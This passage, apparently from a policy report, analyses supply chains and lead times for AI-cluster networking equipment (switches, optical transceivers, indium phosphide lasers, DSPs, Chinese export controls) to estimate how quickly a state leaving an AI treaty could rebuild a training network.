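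Both ranges are for customers the makers are neglecting. Lerner and Aragon attribute the longer waits to makers shifting their attention to AI networks and the largest buyers, so a big AI company may well get its switches sooner, though no one has published a comparable figure for AI switches. A state that had just broken a treaty would be unlikely to get priority, even if sales to it remained legal.

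Components can take much longer to arrive than finished switches. Converge Digest reported from Arista's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 that Arista's components took 38 to 52 weeks to arrive. Only a few months earlier, Gartner had estimated a wait of one to two months for a finished switch. Switches can arrive sooner because their makers order parts well ahead and keep stocks. A modest order can be filled from stock, but an order too large for the stock has to wait for parts, possibly for most of a year.

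The big makers also order parts in advance. 中财网 puts Arista's purchase commitments at $9.7 billion in mid-2026, and Arista expects to receive almost all of the goods within twelve months. A new buyer of the same parts would have to wait behind such orders or pay someone ahead in the queue to give up their place.

Supply had begun to improve by August 2026, when Arista's president, Todd Nightingale, reported "significant improvements" after six months of work on the supply chain, including multiyear agreements with suppliers (Cooney, 2026, *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*). Arista's third-quarter product revenue was 66.9 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Arista delivers 59% Q3 growth on higher product, services turnover*.

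Revenue has grown faster than the amount of equipment sold, because prices have also risen. Morgan suspects that higher prices for components, especially those with memory, account for a fair part of the increase in Ethernet sales. Dell'Oro Group's *Market Prices Skyrocket, Driving Campus Switch Market to Growth in 2Q 2026* (2026) reports a 19 per cent rise in the average price of switches used in offices and campuses.

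All these waits reflect the AI boom, so they would not stay the same under a treaty. A halt to large training runs would remove much of the demand for fast switches. If factories stayed open, queues would shrink, and a state might wait only slightly longer than the equipment takes to make.

### The shortage of 2021–2023

The switch shortage during the pandemic was worse than the present one. Factories and ports closed at times while demand for electronics rose. Switch makers ran short of many components, including cheap power-control chips from old production lines, and could not ship a switch that lacked even one of them. By 2022, many customers who were used to waiting weeks had to wait six months to a year, and some waited longer.

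The recovery took roughly a year, as component supply improved during 2023 and makers worked through their backlogs. By November 2023 Cisco was reporting a fall in new orders, which it attributed to customers still installing recently delivered equipment. Many had ordered early because of the long waits, so the shortage itself had lengthened the queue.

The shortage delayed buyers for months even though their suppliers wanted to sell to them. A state under an embargo would not have willing suppliers, and the embargo might delay a switch without covering every component. But a government that wanted a cluster badly enough could redesign circuit boards and strip parts from other machines to get switches sooner, while few of the ordinary companies buying in 2022 would have done either.

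### The same factories as accelerators

Most advanced switch chips come from factories that also make accelerators. TSMC made about 95 per cent of Broadcom's wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) in fiscal 2025, according to Medici List's summary of Broadcom's annual filing. Nvidia and Marvell also rely on TSMC for their most advanced products.

After fabrication, both kinds of chip also need packaging, in which a contractor mounts the silicon on a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. On the September call, Tan named leading-edge wafers, substrates and high-bandwidth memory as the supplies behind Broadcom's forecast. He expected a new substrate plant in Singapore, due to start operating in fiscal 2027, to ease a key part of the bottleneck.

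A treaty that closed the most advanced fabrication and packaging lines to stop new accelerators would therefore stop the newest switch chips as well. It might still allow adequate switch chips, depending on which lines it closed. Broadcom's 51.2-terabit chip uses a 5-nanometre process, but the 25.6-terabit chip that would suit the reference cluster uses an older 7-nanometre process, and the 12.8-terabit generation before it uses 16 nanometres. With 12.8-terabit chips, the cluster would need about 10,240 switches, twice the original number, and network cards that could spread traffic over slower links. (The switch count is calculated for three tiers with 100 Gbit/s ports.) Most switch chips do not use high-bandwidth memory, so a ban on making that memory would hold back accelerators much more than switches.

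The switch chips would also take few wafers to make. Assuming one wafer yields 40 working switch chips, the 5,120 chips for the reference cluster would take 128 wafers. At the same yield, 65,536 accelerators with one large piece of silicon each would take more than 1,600. Actual yields vary with the size of the chip and the maturity of the process. Closing a production line would prevent it from making the switch chips. If the line stayed open for phone or car chips, inspectors who checked only total output could easily miss 128 wafers, so they would need to know which designs the factory was making.

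Closing the factories would also leave existing stocks of chips and finished switches untouched. Broadcom keeps most of its inventory in a warehouse in Malaysia, according to Medici List. Switch makers and cloud companies hold their own stocks.

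## Who makes the optical transceivers and lasers, and why are they scarce?

Transceivers are scarce in 2026 mainly because the lasers inside them are scarce. Most fast transceivers need laser chips made of indium phosphide, a crystal that few companies can turn into reliable lasers. China has restricted exports of indium phosphide since February 2025. The reference cluster would need about 197,000 transceivers if each one served two links. That is a tiny share of world production, but the biggest buyers have already reserved much of what the laser factories can make.

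### Inside a transceiver

An 800 Gbit/s transceiver typically sends data in eight parallel lanes of 100 Gbit/s each. The electrical signals blur slightly on their way from the switch chip, so a digital signal processor (DSP) first cleans them up. A driver chip amplifies each signal enough to operate a modulator, which changes the brightness of a laser beam about 50 billion times a second. Lenses or microscopic channels guide the light into the fibre. In the transceiver at the other end, photodiodes convert the light into weak electric currents, amplifiers strengthen them, and another DSP recovers the data.

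In *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, an opinion article from the market research firm Yole Group, Vallo ranks digital signal processors (DSPs) second only to lasers as a source of delay. DSPs come mostly from Marvell and Broadcom and must be made in advanced chip factories. Transceiver makers can avoid the DSP with a "linear" design, which relies on the switch chip to clean up the signal. Vallo expects this to work for short, carefully controlled links, but not for long links or the mixed equipment that a state might have to buy.

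Vallo considers connectors, filters and lenses an underrated constraint because faster links need tighter tolerances. During assembly, a machine also has to line up each laser with its fibre or channel to within roughly a micrometre. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce lists this alignment among the limits on output in *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026).

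### EML and continuous-wave lasers

Beyond the reach of multi-mode fibre, transceivers mostly use either electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs) or continuous-wave lasers.

An EML combines a laser and a modulator on one chip. The laser stays on, and the modulator absorbs more or less of its light as the voltage across the modulator changes. Switching the laser on and off would make its wavelength vary, which smears the signal over a long fibre. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*, which reports TrendForce's research, describes EMLs as ideal for speeds above 800 Gbit/s and distances over 2 kilometres. Each lane needs its own EML, so an eight-lane module needs eight.

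In silicon photonics, a continuous-wave laser supplies steady light and a separate silicon chip modulates it. This laser is simpler than one that also modulates its own light, so more companies can make it. One laser often feeds two or four lanes, and an ordinary chip factory can make the silicon chip. Most modules at 800 Gbit/s and above now have silicon photonics designs, according to *SiPh shifts optical module bottleneck upstream* (Hsu, 2026).

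Silicon photonics still needs indium phosphide, because silicon can guide, split and modulate light but can hardly produce any. An electron in a semiconductor can give off light when it drops to a lower energy level. It can do this directly in indium phosphide, but in silicon its momentum also has to change, which takes a vibration of the crystal, and most of the energy turns into heat first. 许 notes in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻*, a Chinese news article on the shortage, that the silicon photonics platforms of Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco all need an indium phosphide laser for this reason. Vallo thinks the switch to silicon photonics has therefore moved the shortage from EMLs to continuous-wave lasers and the factories that make the silicon chips.

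Short links can avoid indium phosphide because multi-mode transceivers typically use vertical-cavity lasers (VCSELs) grown on gallium arsenide. If each pod of 1,024 accelerators in the reference cluster fit within the 50-metre reach of multi-mode fibre, only the links to the core switches, a third of the total, would need indium phosphide lasers. (This is a calculation from the three-tier layout, which has 65,536 links at each level.) The shortage of these lasers would still delay the complete cluster, but the state could run separate pods without them.

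### From indium to finished module

The table lists the leading companies at each stage. The information comes mainly from Vallo, TrendForce's research and *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on indium phosphide.

| Stage | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Raw indium | Zinc and tin smelters | China, for more than half of output |
| High-purity indium | Dowa, JX Metals | Japan |
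| Indium phosphide substrate | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX Metals | Japan; United States, with plants in China (AXT) |
| EML | Lumentum, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | United States, Japan |
| Continuous-wave laser | Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent, LandMark/LuxNet | United States, Japan, Taiwan |
| Photodiode | Coherent, MACOM, Broadcom, Lumentum | United States |
| DSP | Marvell, Broadcom | United States |
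| Finished module | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | China, United States |

Indium is a by-product of zinc and tin smelting, so smelters don't produce more of it just because laser makers will pay more. Refiners purify it to at least 99.9999 per cent. Other companies then grow crystals of indium phosphide and slice them into thin discs called substrates. Zhou estimates that the three leading companies supply more than 90 per cent of these substrates. AXT, an American company, moved all its indium phosphide production to China to be near the raw material.

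A laser maker or a specialist then grows very thin layers of crystal on the disc, a step called epitaxy. These layers produce the light, and their composition sets its wavelength. The maker then etches the disc, adds metal contacts and cuts it into chips. Photodiodes for these links also start as indium phosphide wafers. According to DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave*, another account of TrendForce's research, many laser makers have reserved their own epitaxy equipment for lasers and sent other work to specialists such as IntelliEPI and VPEC.

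Estimates of who controls the lasers vary. Semiconductor Today, citing TrendForce, reports that Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric together hold about 72 per cent of the EML market. Zhou writes that Lumentum and Coherent alone control more than 80 per cent of high-end indium phosphide chips. By TrendForce's figures, those two cannot hold that much of the laser market as a whole, because its three largest suppliers, Lumentum, Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric, together have only 55 per cent. Either way, if the American and Japanese companies refused to sell, the world would lose most of its supply.

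China is much stronger in the final stage of production. Vallo reports that it leads in high-volume assembly and testing, and that two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, earned the most from data-centre transceivers in 2025. American cloud companies rely on Chinese factories, which rely on foreign DSPs and lasers. China could therefore assemble the reference cluster's transceivers at home but might struggle to get the DSPs and lasers for them. The United States would have better access to these parts but less assembly capacity.

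Chinese companies also make indium phosphide lasers, and their output is growing. AXT estimated that China accounted for about 30 per cent of world demand for indium phosphide in the second quarter of 2026 and might approach 40 per cent by the fourth quarter. But Lumentum told investors in August that Chinese factories had not yet had a material effect on its business, and claimed a clear lead in technology and yield (StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Lumentum has an interest in saying so, but it could hardly have sold out at rising prices if Chinese rivals had plenty of equivalent lasers to offer.

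### Why output grows slowly

Laser makers use small wafers of indium phosphide. 许 puts their usual diameter at 2 to 4 inches, compared with 12 inches for silicon. A 12-inch wafer has 16 times the area of a 3-inch one, so a silicon factory gets far more chips from each pass through its machines. Indium phosphide is also brittle, and large crystals with few defects are difficult to grow.

Coherent is moving to 6-inch wafers, which have four times the area of its older 3-inch ones. Its chief executive said that the new line already had a better yield than the old one, and that the company would double its internal capacity by the end of June 2026, a quarter ahead of schedule. It plans to more than double capacity again by the end of 2027. Converting a running factory is faster than building a new one, but Han found in July that existing suppliers had not yet fully met demand (*InP substrates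 emerge as strategic asset*, 2026).

The steps after wafer production are slow as well. DQIndia reports that new production equipment is slow to arrive and that cutting and testing the lasers is labour-intensive. Makers run the chips under stress, usually at high temperature, to find those that would fail early. Many outsource this work, and the contractors have become a bottleneck too.

A large customer then has to approve the product, a process called qualification. Cloud companies test samples of a new laser or transceiver, often for months, before using it in a cluster, since one faulty transceiver can slow a whole training job. Vallo argues that the main shortage is of this qualified capacity rather than of raw indium phosphide wafers.

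Hsu and Zhou attribute more of the shortage to substrates. Zhou cites an estimate from Yole, Vallo's own firm, that demand in 2026 will reach the equivalent of 2.6 to 3 million 2-inch wafers, while effective capacity is only about 750,000. That would leave more than 70 per cent of demand unmet. Lumentum's shortfall is less than half as large, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate unless the company has been using up stocks or getting far more than its share of substrates. Buyers may also have ordered more substrates than they need, as switch customers did in 2022.

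If Vallo is right, a government in a hurry has more options than a cloud company, because it could accept lasers that had passed only a short test, replace the ones that failed and put up with more interruptions to training. Shorter testing would not help if the real shortage were of substrates.

### The shortage of 2026

TrendForce forecast that makers would ship 24 million transceivers of 800 Gbit/s or faster in 2025 and nearly 63 million in 2026, according to DQIndia. Vallo expects about 150 million over 2026 and 2027, so if both forecasts hold, about 87 million would ship in 2027.

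Laser makers have expanded quickly to keep up with demand. In June 2026 TrendForce expected them to double their combined monthly capacity for EMLs and continuous-wave lasers that year, to about 50.7 million. At that rate they would make about 600 million lasers in twelve months, while 63 million modules with eight EMLs each would need about 500 million. Silicon photonics modules need fewer lasers. The supply available for these modules will be smaller than 600 million, however, because the new capacity arrived during the year, slower transceivers and telecoms equipment also need lasers, and some of the output will fail testing or lack a customer's approval.

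Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in July that the company was shipping over 30 per cent less than customers asked for, even with five indium phosphide factories. The gap had been 25 to 30 per cent a quarter earlier. Hurlston predicted that the shortage would become worse than the one in memory chips. 许 points out that Lumentum's share price depends heavily on how long the shortage lasts, so Hurlston had an interest in making this prediction.

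Lumentum's sales support the claim of strong demand. Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* reports record shipments of EMLs in the quarter to June, driven mainly by the 100 Gbit/s version. A 400 Gbit/s transceiver with four lanes can use the same laser, so the reference cluster would still compete with the largest AI companies for lasers even if it used older, slower ports.

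Nvidia secured its supply early by reserving so much EML capacity that lead times for other buyers stretched beyond 2027, according to DQIndia. In March 2026 it also invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, according to *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026). Coherent's order backlog now extends to 2028. These waits are for lasers, so a transceiver maker with lasers in stock could deliver finished modules much sooner.

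The shortage has not faded yet. On 2 November 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reported that Lumentum's capacity for these components was effectively sold out, and later that month Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described indium phosphide as "tightly constrained". Forecasters disagreed about how long the shortage would last. In April the research firm LightCounting expected it to fade by the end of 2026, and Coherent's early expansion seemed to support that view. A treaty would remove much of the demand behind the shortage.

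The reference cluster needs only 197,000 modules, a little over one day's supply at the 63 million that TrendForce forecast for 2026. If every module used eight EMLs, they would contain about 1.6 million lasers, or roughly one day of world production capacity. Both calculations assume 800 Gbit/s modules with two 400 Gbit/s ports. As with switches, the delay would therefore depend almost entirely on finding a willing seller and on the state's place in the queue. Getting modules from an ally with reserved capacity, or seizing modules already in the country, could greatly shorten the wait.

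### China's export controls

In February 2025 China's commerce ministry and customs administration put indium phosphide under export control. Zhou writes that the measure, Announcement No. 10, also covers related production technology and two compounds used in epitaxy, trimethylindium and triethylindium. Exports are still allowed, but each customer's order needs a permit. Zhou does not list finished transceivers among the controlled items, so the measure restricts foreign laser makers much more directly than Chinese companies that assemble modules.

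AXT has felt the effects most clearly, because everything it makes has to leave China with a permit unless the buyer is there too. It received its first indium phosphide permits in late June 2025. That October it told investors that a permit took about 60 business days, or roughly three months (AllMind AI's *AXTI Q3 2025 Earnings Call*). Sales then rose and fell with the ministry's decisions:

| Quarter | AXT's indium phosphide revenue |
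|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $3.6 million |
| July–September 2025 | $13.1 million |
| October–December 2025 | $8.0 million |
| January–March 2026 | $13.6 million |
| April–June 2026 | $30.7 million |

Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026) attributes AXT's weak fourth quarter mainly to a lack of export permits for indium phosphide. This especially reduced direct sales to the United States. North America provided 1 per cent of AXT's revenue from all products in early 2026, down from 6 per cent a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026).

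*China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) described delayed licences and soaring prices as late as June 2026. In late August, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reported that China had recently eased some controls on substrates, according to companies in the supply chain. AXT's management said the same month that permits had become more regular in some regions, though it still could not predict when they would arrive.

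AXT's record quarter makes the easing look larger than it was. Revenue was $30.7 million, far above the company's forecast of $17 million (Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*, 2026), but more than half came from customers in China, who need no permit (StatementDog's *AXT, Inc. (AXTI) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Exports brought in at most about $15 million. That is still more than four times AXT's total indium phosphide sales a year earlier, so AXT was clearly getting export permits.

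AXT expects to expand its capacity enough to support about $60 million of indium phosphide substrate sales a quarter by the end of 2026 and $130 million by the end of 2027. The new plants will also be in China. China could withhold the permits to stop another country from rebuilding its networks, but the effect would take time to reach transceiver buyers. Laser makers would first use up their stocks, and Sumitomo Electric and JX Metals would keep producing substrates in Japan for as long as they could get indium. The permits would not limit China's own rebuilding, so other countries would have to withhold lasers and DSPs to prevent it.

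### Co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics replace plug-in transceivers with optical parts mounted beside the switch chip, inside the same package. The electrical signals travel a much shorter distance, which saves power. Designers often keep the laser outside the package, in a separate plug-in module, because heat from the switch chip would shorten its life.

Nvidia claims that its co-packaged switches need a quarter as many lasers per port as pluggable modules and are 3.5 times as power-efficient. But each laser has to be more powerful because it supplies more lanes, and high-power lasers are harder to make. 许 also expects growth in the number of ports to outweigh the saving in lasers per port. Nvidia's largest co-packaged Spectrum-X model has 512 ports of 800 Gbit/s.

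Few clusters will depend on this technology before 2028. Lumentum expects demand for the necessary lasers to pick up in the second half of 2027 and its leading customer to deploy the switches at scale in 2028 (鲍, in *Lumentum电话会*). Vallo cites a 2025 Yole forecast that the technology would not materially affect pluggable modules for three years. Most accelerators that entered storage in the next year or two would therefore come from clusters with pluggable transceivers.

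In later clusters, there would be fewer kinds of parts to withhold under a treaty, because co-packaged switches have optics built in. If the reference cluster used these switches throughout and its server links were optical, 327,680 of its 393,216 transceiver ends would be inside the switches, and only the 65,536 at the network cards would be separate. Removing the switches would also remove five-sixths of the optics. To replace them with ordinary switches, a state would also have to find pluggable modules to fill them.

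A state that bought or hid co-packaged switches would get most of the scarce optics with them, so the transceiver shortage would no longer delay it. If the lasers are in plug-in modules, inspectors could remove the modules and leave the switches in place. The switches would then have no light source until the state found compatible replacements, which would probably come from far fewer suppliers than standard transceivers do.

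Optics may eventually move inside the racks too. Lumentum reports early orders for optical parts that would connect equipment within a rack, where Nvidia's NVL72 still uses copper. If makers build such parts into the accelerator's package, the optics will go into storage with the chip, and only an external laser could be stored separately.

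## How fast could a state get networking equipment after leaving a treaty?

With willing suppliers and open factories, a state could probably get new switches and transceivers in five to eight months, even if manufacturers had to make every chip from scratch. If the chips were already in stock, it would take six to twelve weeks. Both estimates are calculated from general manufacturing times and are shorter than many waits in 2026. Getting new equipment would take far longer if the factories had closed years earlier, though a state that could take enough equipment from its own data centres would have little need for it.

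### Queue time and production time

In October 2026, Lumentum's chief executive said the company had sold all its optical capacity until early 2029, according to 东方财富网's *2029年之前产能已卖光！光芯片概念梳理* (2026). The parts take months to make, but a new customer would wait more than two years for them.

Before the boom, the network operator RETN waited about three months for optical equipment. It now generally waits 12 to 15 months, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). If the equipment takes no longer to make than it did then, at least three-quarters of the current wait is time spent in the queue. The share may be somewhat different for equipment used inside data centres, because RETN runs long-distance networks.

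A treaty that stopped companies from building training clusters would remove many of the orders in the queue, but perhaps not all. Dell'Oro expects AI to drive more than half of the sales growth over the next few years in "front-end" switches, which connect servers to users and storage. IEEE ComSoc links this growth mainly to running models, which a treaty might allow. If that demand continued, it would keep some orders in the queue and keep the factories open.

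Production time is easier to estimate. Factories build chips in patterned layers, and *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the American electronic components trade association ECIA, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer. A 7-nanometre chip has 80 to 85 layers, and a 5-nanometre chip has about 100. Packaging and testing take another four to eight weeks.

The 25.6-terabit switch chip that would suit the reference cluster uses a 7-nanometre process, so making it would take three and a half to six months. With another two to four weeks to build and test the switch around it, the total would be four to seven months.

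The slowest part of a transceiver to make is probably the signal processor (DSP). DSPs for 800 Gbit/s modules commonly use a 5-nanometre process, which gives a total of five to eight months, including the same allowance for assembly. The lasers could be made at the same time. Laser makers do not publish comparable figures, so the calculation assumes that lasers take no longer than DSPs. Lasers have far fewer patterned layers, but they also need extra crystal growth and stress testing.

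| What the supplier has in stock | Time to a finished switch | Time to a finished transceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Finished goods | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |
| Finished wafers, not yet cut into chips | 6–12 weeks | 6–12 weeks |
| Blank wafers only | 4–7 months | 5–8 months |

ECIA notes that large orders often need the full production cycle, but the quantity would add little to these times if a big manufacturer took the order. CIG, a Chinese transceiver maker, has a design capacity of about a million high-speed modules a month (张, 2026, *光芯片“产能竞赛”升温，源杰科技一年三度扩产*). At that rate it could assemble the reference cluster's 197,000 modules in six days. A government could also shorten the chip stage by ordering a factory to process its wafers first, because wafers spend much of that stage waiting between steps.

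Nvidia's experience with the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market, suggests that restarting production of a chip can take longer than making it. The American government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, and Nvidia gave up its production slots at TSMC, which gave them to other products (TrendForce, 2025). That July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that restarting the H20 supply chain would take nine months, even though the design was current and the production lines had been making it three months earlier. Part of the nine months was presumably a wait for new slots, which a treaty might free up. The H20 also needs high-bandwidth memory, which most switch chips do not.

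Nvidia still had 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s when Huang made that estimate, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). If a treaty abruptly cancelled cluster orders, makers of switches and transceivers could be left with similar stocks. A state that left in the treaty's first year or two might then wait only for delivery, unless the treaty also covered unsold equipment.

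### What happens to idle factories

Those stocks would shrink or become obsolete over time. Without orders, manufacturers would also close their production lines or use them for other products, skilled staff would leave, and suppliers would stop making older components.

Laser production is especially vulnerable to the loss of staff because it depends so much on how each company grows its crystals. *磷化铟比稀土还缺？* (虎嗅网, 2026) explains that the companies keep these recipes to themselves and mostly make their own chips. Another factory therefore could not easily replace a laser maker that had closed. It would also need crystal-growing machines, about 90 per cent of which are made by one German company, Aixtron.

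A slump of a year or so does much less damage. Revenue at the Chinese laser maker Yuanjie (源杰科技) fell by 49 per cent in 2023 as telecoms and data-centre customers bought less, according to its filing *关于对上海证券交易所2023年年度报告的事后审核问询函回复的公告* (2024). In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier. On 30 November it announced a new laser line in a rented building in Suzhou, with a planned construction time of 12 months, which is a useful estimate of how long a working laser company needs to add a line. Normal customer approval takes additional time, according to 21世纪经济报道's *CPO量产并未延期 卡点是上游的磷化铟激光芯片* (2026).

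The American Stinger missile shows how slow a restart can be after a much longer gap. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that in April 2022 the chief executive of Raytheon, its maker, said the Pentagon had not bought one in about 18 years and some components were no longer on sale. The US Army ordered 1,700 the following month. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) quotes a Raytheon executive's estimate that missiles would start coming off the line after about 30 months, most of it spent setting up the factory and training its workers. Raytheon brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach them, took old test equipment out of storage, and redesigned circuit boards.

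The first missiles from that order arrived in 2026, four years after the Army placed it, according to InternetUA's *США заново вчаться виробляти ПЗРК Stinger, який раптом знову став потрібен* (2026), citing a military magazine. SpaceWar reported that Raytheon was already restarting the line for a $340 million foreign order from 2021, so the four years understate the effort.

Most networking equipment should come back faster than the Stinger did. A state would not need the exact switch it had before, since a newer Ethernet model would usually work, and no one would have to certify it as a weapon. Phone companies and ordinary data centres would also keep buying lasers, fibre and switches, so many of the necessary workers would still be in the industry. A delay of several years would become likely only if the treaty also shrank the civilian market.

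The exception is Nvidia's NVLink switch tray. Only one company makes it, it has no use outside Nvidia's AI systems, and a tray from a later generation might not fit an older rack. If inspectors had removed the trays from stored racks and Nvidia had stopped making them for ten years, the state would have a problem much like Raytheon's.

### Equipment already in the country

Instead of buying networking equipment, a government could requisition it, taking it from companies by law or by force. Possible sources include inference data centres, ordinary cloud data centres, telecoms networks, distributors' warehouses and the spare parts that operators keep for repairs.

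There is no public count of the fast switches and transceivers in use, but shipments indicate the scale. TrendForce's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about 87 million transceivers of 800 Gbit/s or faster, and the reference cluster needs 0.2 per cent of that number. Most of the transceivers went into AI clusters, and a treaty might lock many of those away.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of AI supercomputing power and China 15 per cent. If these transceivers are distributed in the same way, the United States would have about 65 million and China about 13 million. To supply one reference cluster, the American government would need 0.3 per cent of its country's total, and the Chinese government 1.5 per cent, and each would have to find them outside sealed storage. Operators' spares alone could amount to that much. This is a rough calculation, and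 China may well use a larger share of slower modules.

Fast switches are plentiful too. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, the reference cluster's network costs about $96,000 per switch, including optics. Based on IDC's figures, buyers spent roughly $7 billion on switches of 200 Gbit/s or faster in the first quarter of 2026. At $96,000 each, that would buy about 73,000 switches, enough for 14 such clusters.

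Much of the other equipment in civilian networks would be too slow.

| Where the equipment is | Typical port speed | Usefulness for the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Inference data centres | 400–800 Gbit/s | High |
| Large cloud data centres, between racks | 100–800 Gbit/s | High at newer sites |
| Links between data centres | 100–800 Gbit/s | Some; many of the optics are for long distances |
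| Company server rooms | 10–100 Gbit/s | Low |
| Phone and broadband access networks | 1–25 Gbit/s | Almost none |

(Speeds vary from site to site.)

The stock of equipment that connects data centres is growing quickly. *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates* (Tomás, 2026) reports that spending on the optical parts of this equipment rose 40 per cent in 2025 and was forecast to rise another 40 per cent in 2026, which would nearly double annual spending in two years.

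Using slower switches would cost the state more than speed. Many 100 Gbit/s switches have only 32 ports, and a three-tier tree of those can connect just 8,192 accelerators. For 65,536, the state would need a fourth tier and about 14,300 switches, nearly three times as many as in the original design, and each accelerator would get a quarter of the bandwidth. (The count uses the same tree layout, with seven switch ports per accelerator.)

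Removing the equipment would be quick. According to IEEE ComSoc, swapping a plug-in transceiver takes about two minutes. At that pace, 100 technicians working eight hours a day could pull 197,000 modules in a little over a week. Sorting them would take longer, because modules differ in reach, connector and speed, and a mixture of brands would need more testing. Removing the modules would also shut down services that the state's companies and citizens use.

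Inference data centres have the most suitable networking equipment, but a government that controlled them might have little reason to remove it. Deutsche Telekom's AI site in Germany has about 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, with 20,000 more planned, according to IEEE ComSoc. If such a site already has a fast network, a state could train on it directly instead of moving its switches to a warehouse of sealed chips. Removing the network fabric from stored chips would then do little to slow the state's return to training unless the treaty also limited the networks of data centres that remained in use.

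### The United States and China without trade

A state could also order new equipment from domestic companies. The United States and China have the largest networking industries and nearly opposite strengths.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Indium and indium phosphide substrates | Weak; depends on Japan and on AXT's plants in China | Strong |
| Laser chips | Strong | Growing; a generation behind in EMLs |
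| DSPs | Strong in design; TSMC makes most of the chips | Weak |
| Switch chips | Strong in design; TSMC makes most of the chips | Some designs; limited advanced manufacturing |
| Transceiver assembly | Limited | Strong |
| Circuit boards and switch assembly | Limited; companies rely on contractors abroad | Strong |

If trade stopped, the United States would first run short of assembled transceivers. The American government has considered cutting off part of this supply itself. In August, Li (2026) warned in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that a proposed ban on new Chinese transceivers could take effect before Western suppliers had enough capacity to replace them, leaving GPUs idle. In October, 钛媒体's *FCC阴影下，中国光芯片的生死竞速* discussed the risk that American restrictions would spread from finished modules to the chips inside them.

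Li's warning is about the whole industry, which buys about 300 times as many modules a year as one reference cluster needs. The American companies Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics already make transceivers, and American law lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. A factory making only 50,000 modules a month could supply the cluster in four months.

Ordinary parts might be a bigger nuisance. In *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules*, Jing (2026) reported long waits for memory, circuit boards and simple electrical components. Asian factories make most of these, but the United States could probably get enough for 5,120 switches by taking boards and parts from other products.

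China's position is harder to judge. It would have little trouble with substrates or assembly, and its lasers are probably good enough for the reference cluster. Chinese companies mass-produce 100 Gbit/s EMLs, which the cluster could use, according to 虎嗅网. The 200 Gbit/s version, which the newest modules need, should reach volume production in China around 2028. A recent order suggests that Chinese continuous-wave lasers are also selling well. In November, a single customer ordered 1.74 billion yuan of high-power lasers from Yuanjie, more than the company's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026. However, 钛媒体 also reports that Chinese companies have found it harder than the market expected to raise laser yields and capacity.

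The DSPs are a more serious gap. 张 writes that shortages of DSPs and EMLs already hold back deliveries at Chinese transceiver makers, even while trade is open. China could avoid DSPs by using linear transceivers, but it would then need a better switch chip, which is also difficult to make.

Manufacturing capacity would probably be sufficient, since one cluster needs so few chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, already makes 7-nanometre-class processors for Huawei. Assuming only 10 working switch chips per wafer, a quarter of the yield assumed earlier, 5,120 switches would take 512 wafers. Assuming 200 working DSPs per wafer, 197,000 modules would take about a thousand. Obtaining designs that suit SMIC's processes would be harder. Developing an advanced chip normally takes well over a year, so a state that began only after leaving the treaty would face a long delay, while one that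 had prepared the designs in advance might need only the production time.

Existing stocks would also give China time. At the 2026 rate of 63 million fast transceivers a year worldwide, factories making half of them would use about 600,000 DSPs a week, if each module had one. One week's stock would supply three reference clusters. An embargo would hurt China more if it wanted dozens of clusters, or if those stocks had already run down under the treaty.

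The United States and China both rely on factories elsewhere. American chip designers depend on TSMC's plants in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant can make chips on a sufficiently advanced process, but designers who have not already moved their designs there would need time to do so. China still needs foreign machines to make advanced chips, and Aixtron's near-monopoly affects both countries. Factories could keep using the machines they have, so a shortage of spare parts would take a while to stop production.

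### Huawei's systems and Chinese self-sufficiency

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the strongest evidence that China can build a large AI network without American equipment. Huawei designed the accelerators and their network interfaces, and has shown it can install optics in very large numbers.

A state may be able to design a system without being able to make all of its parts. Patel and colleagues, who analysed Huawei's CloudMatrix in 2025, noted that its accelerators relied on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and wafers mostly from TSMC, although SMIC could also make the chips. Huawei has not published a list of who makes the switch chips, lasers and DSPs. DIGITIMES reported in May 2026 that Huawei had invested in an indium phosphide chip start-up, which suggests that it wanted a more secure supply of lasers.

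China could also take parts from Huawei's systems. The reference cluster has 393,216 transceiver ends at 400 Gbit/s, as many as the transceivers in 57 CloudMatrix systems, which contain about 22,000 Ascend accelerators. If the modules fit the other equipment, China could build the cluster's optical links by taking those systems apart. It would lose the use of their accelerators, so this makes sense only if the stored chips are much better or more numerous. The CloudMatrix's scale-up switches would be less useful because they work with Huawei's own accelerators.

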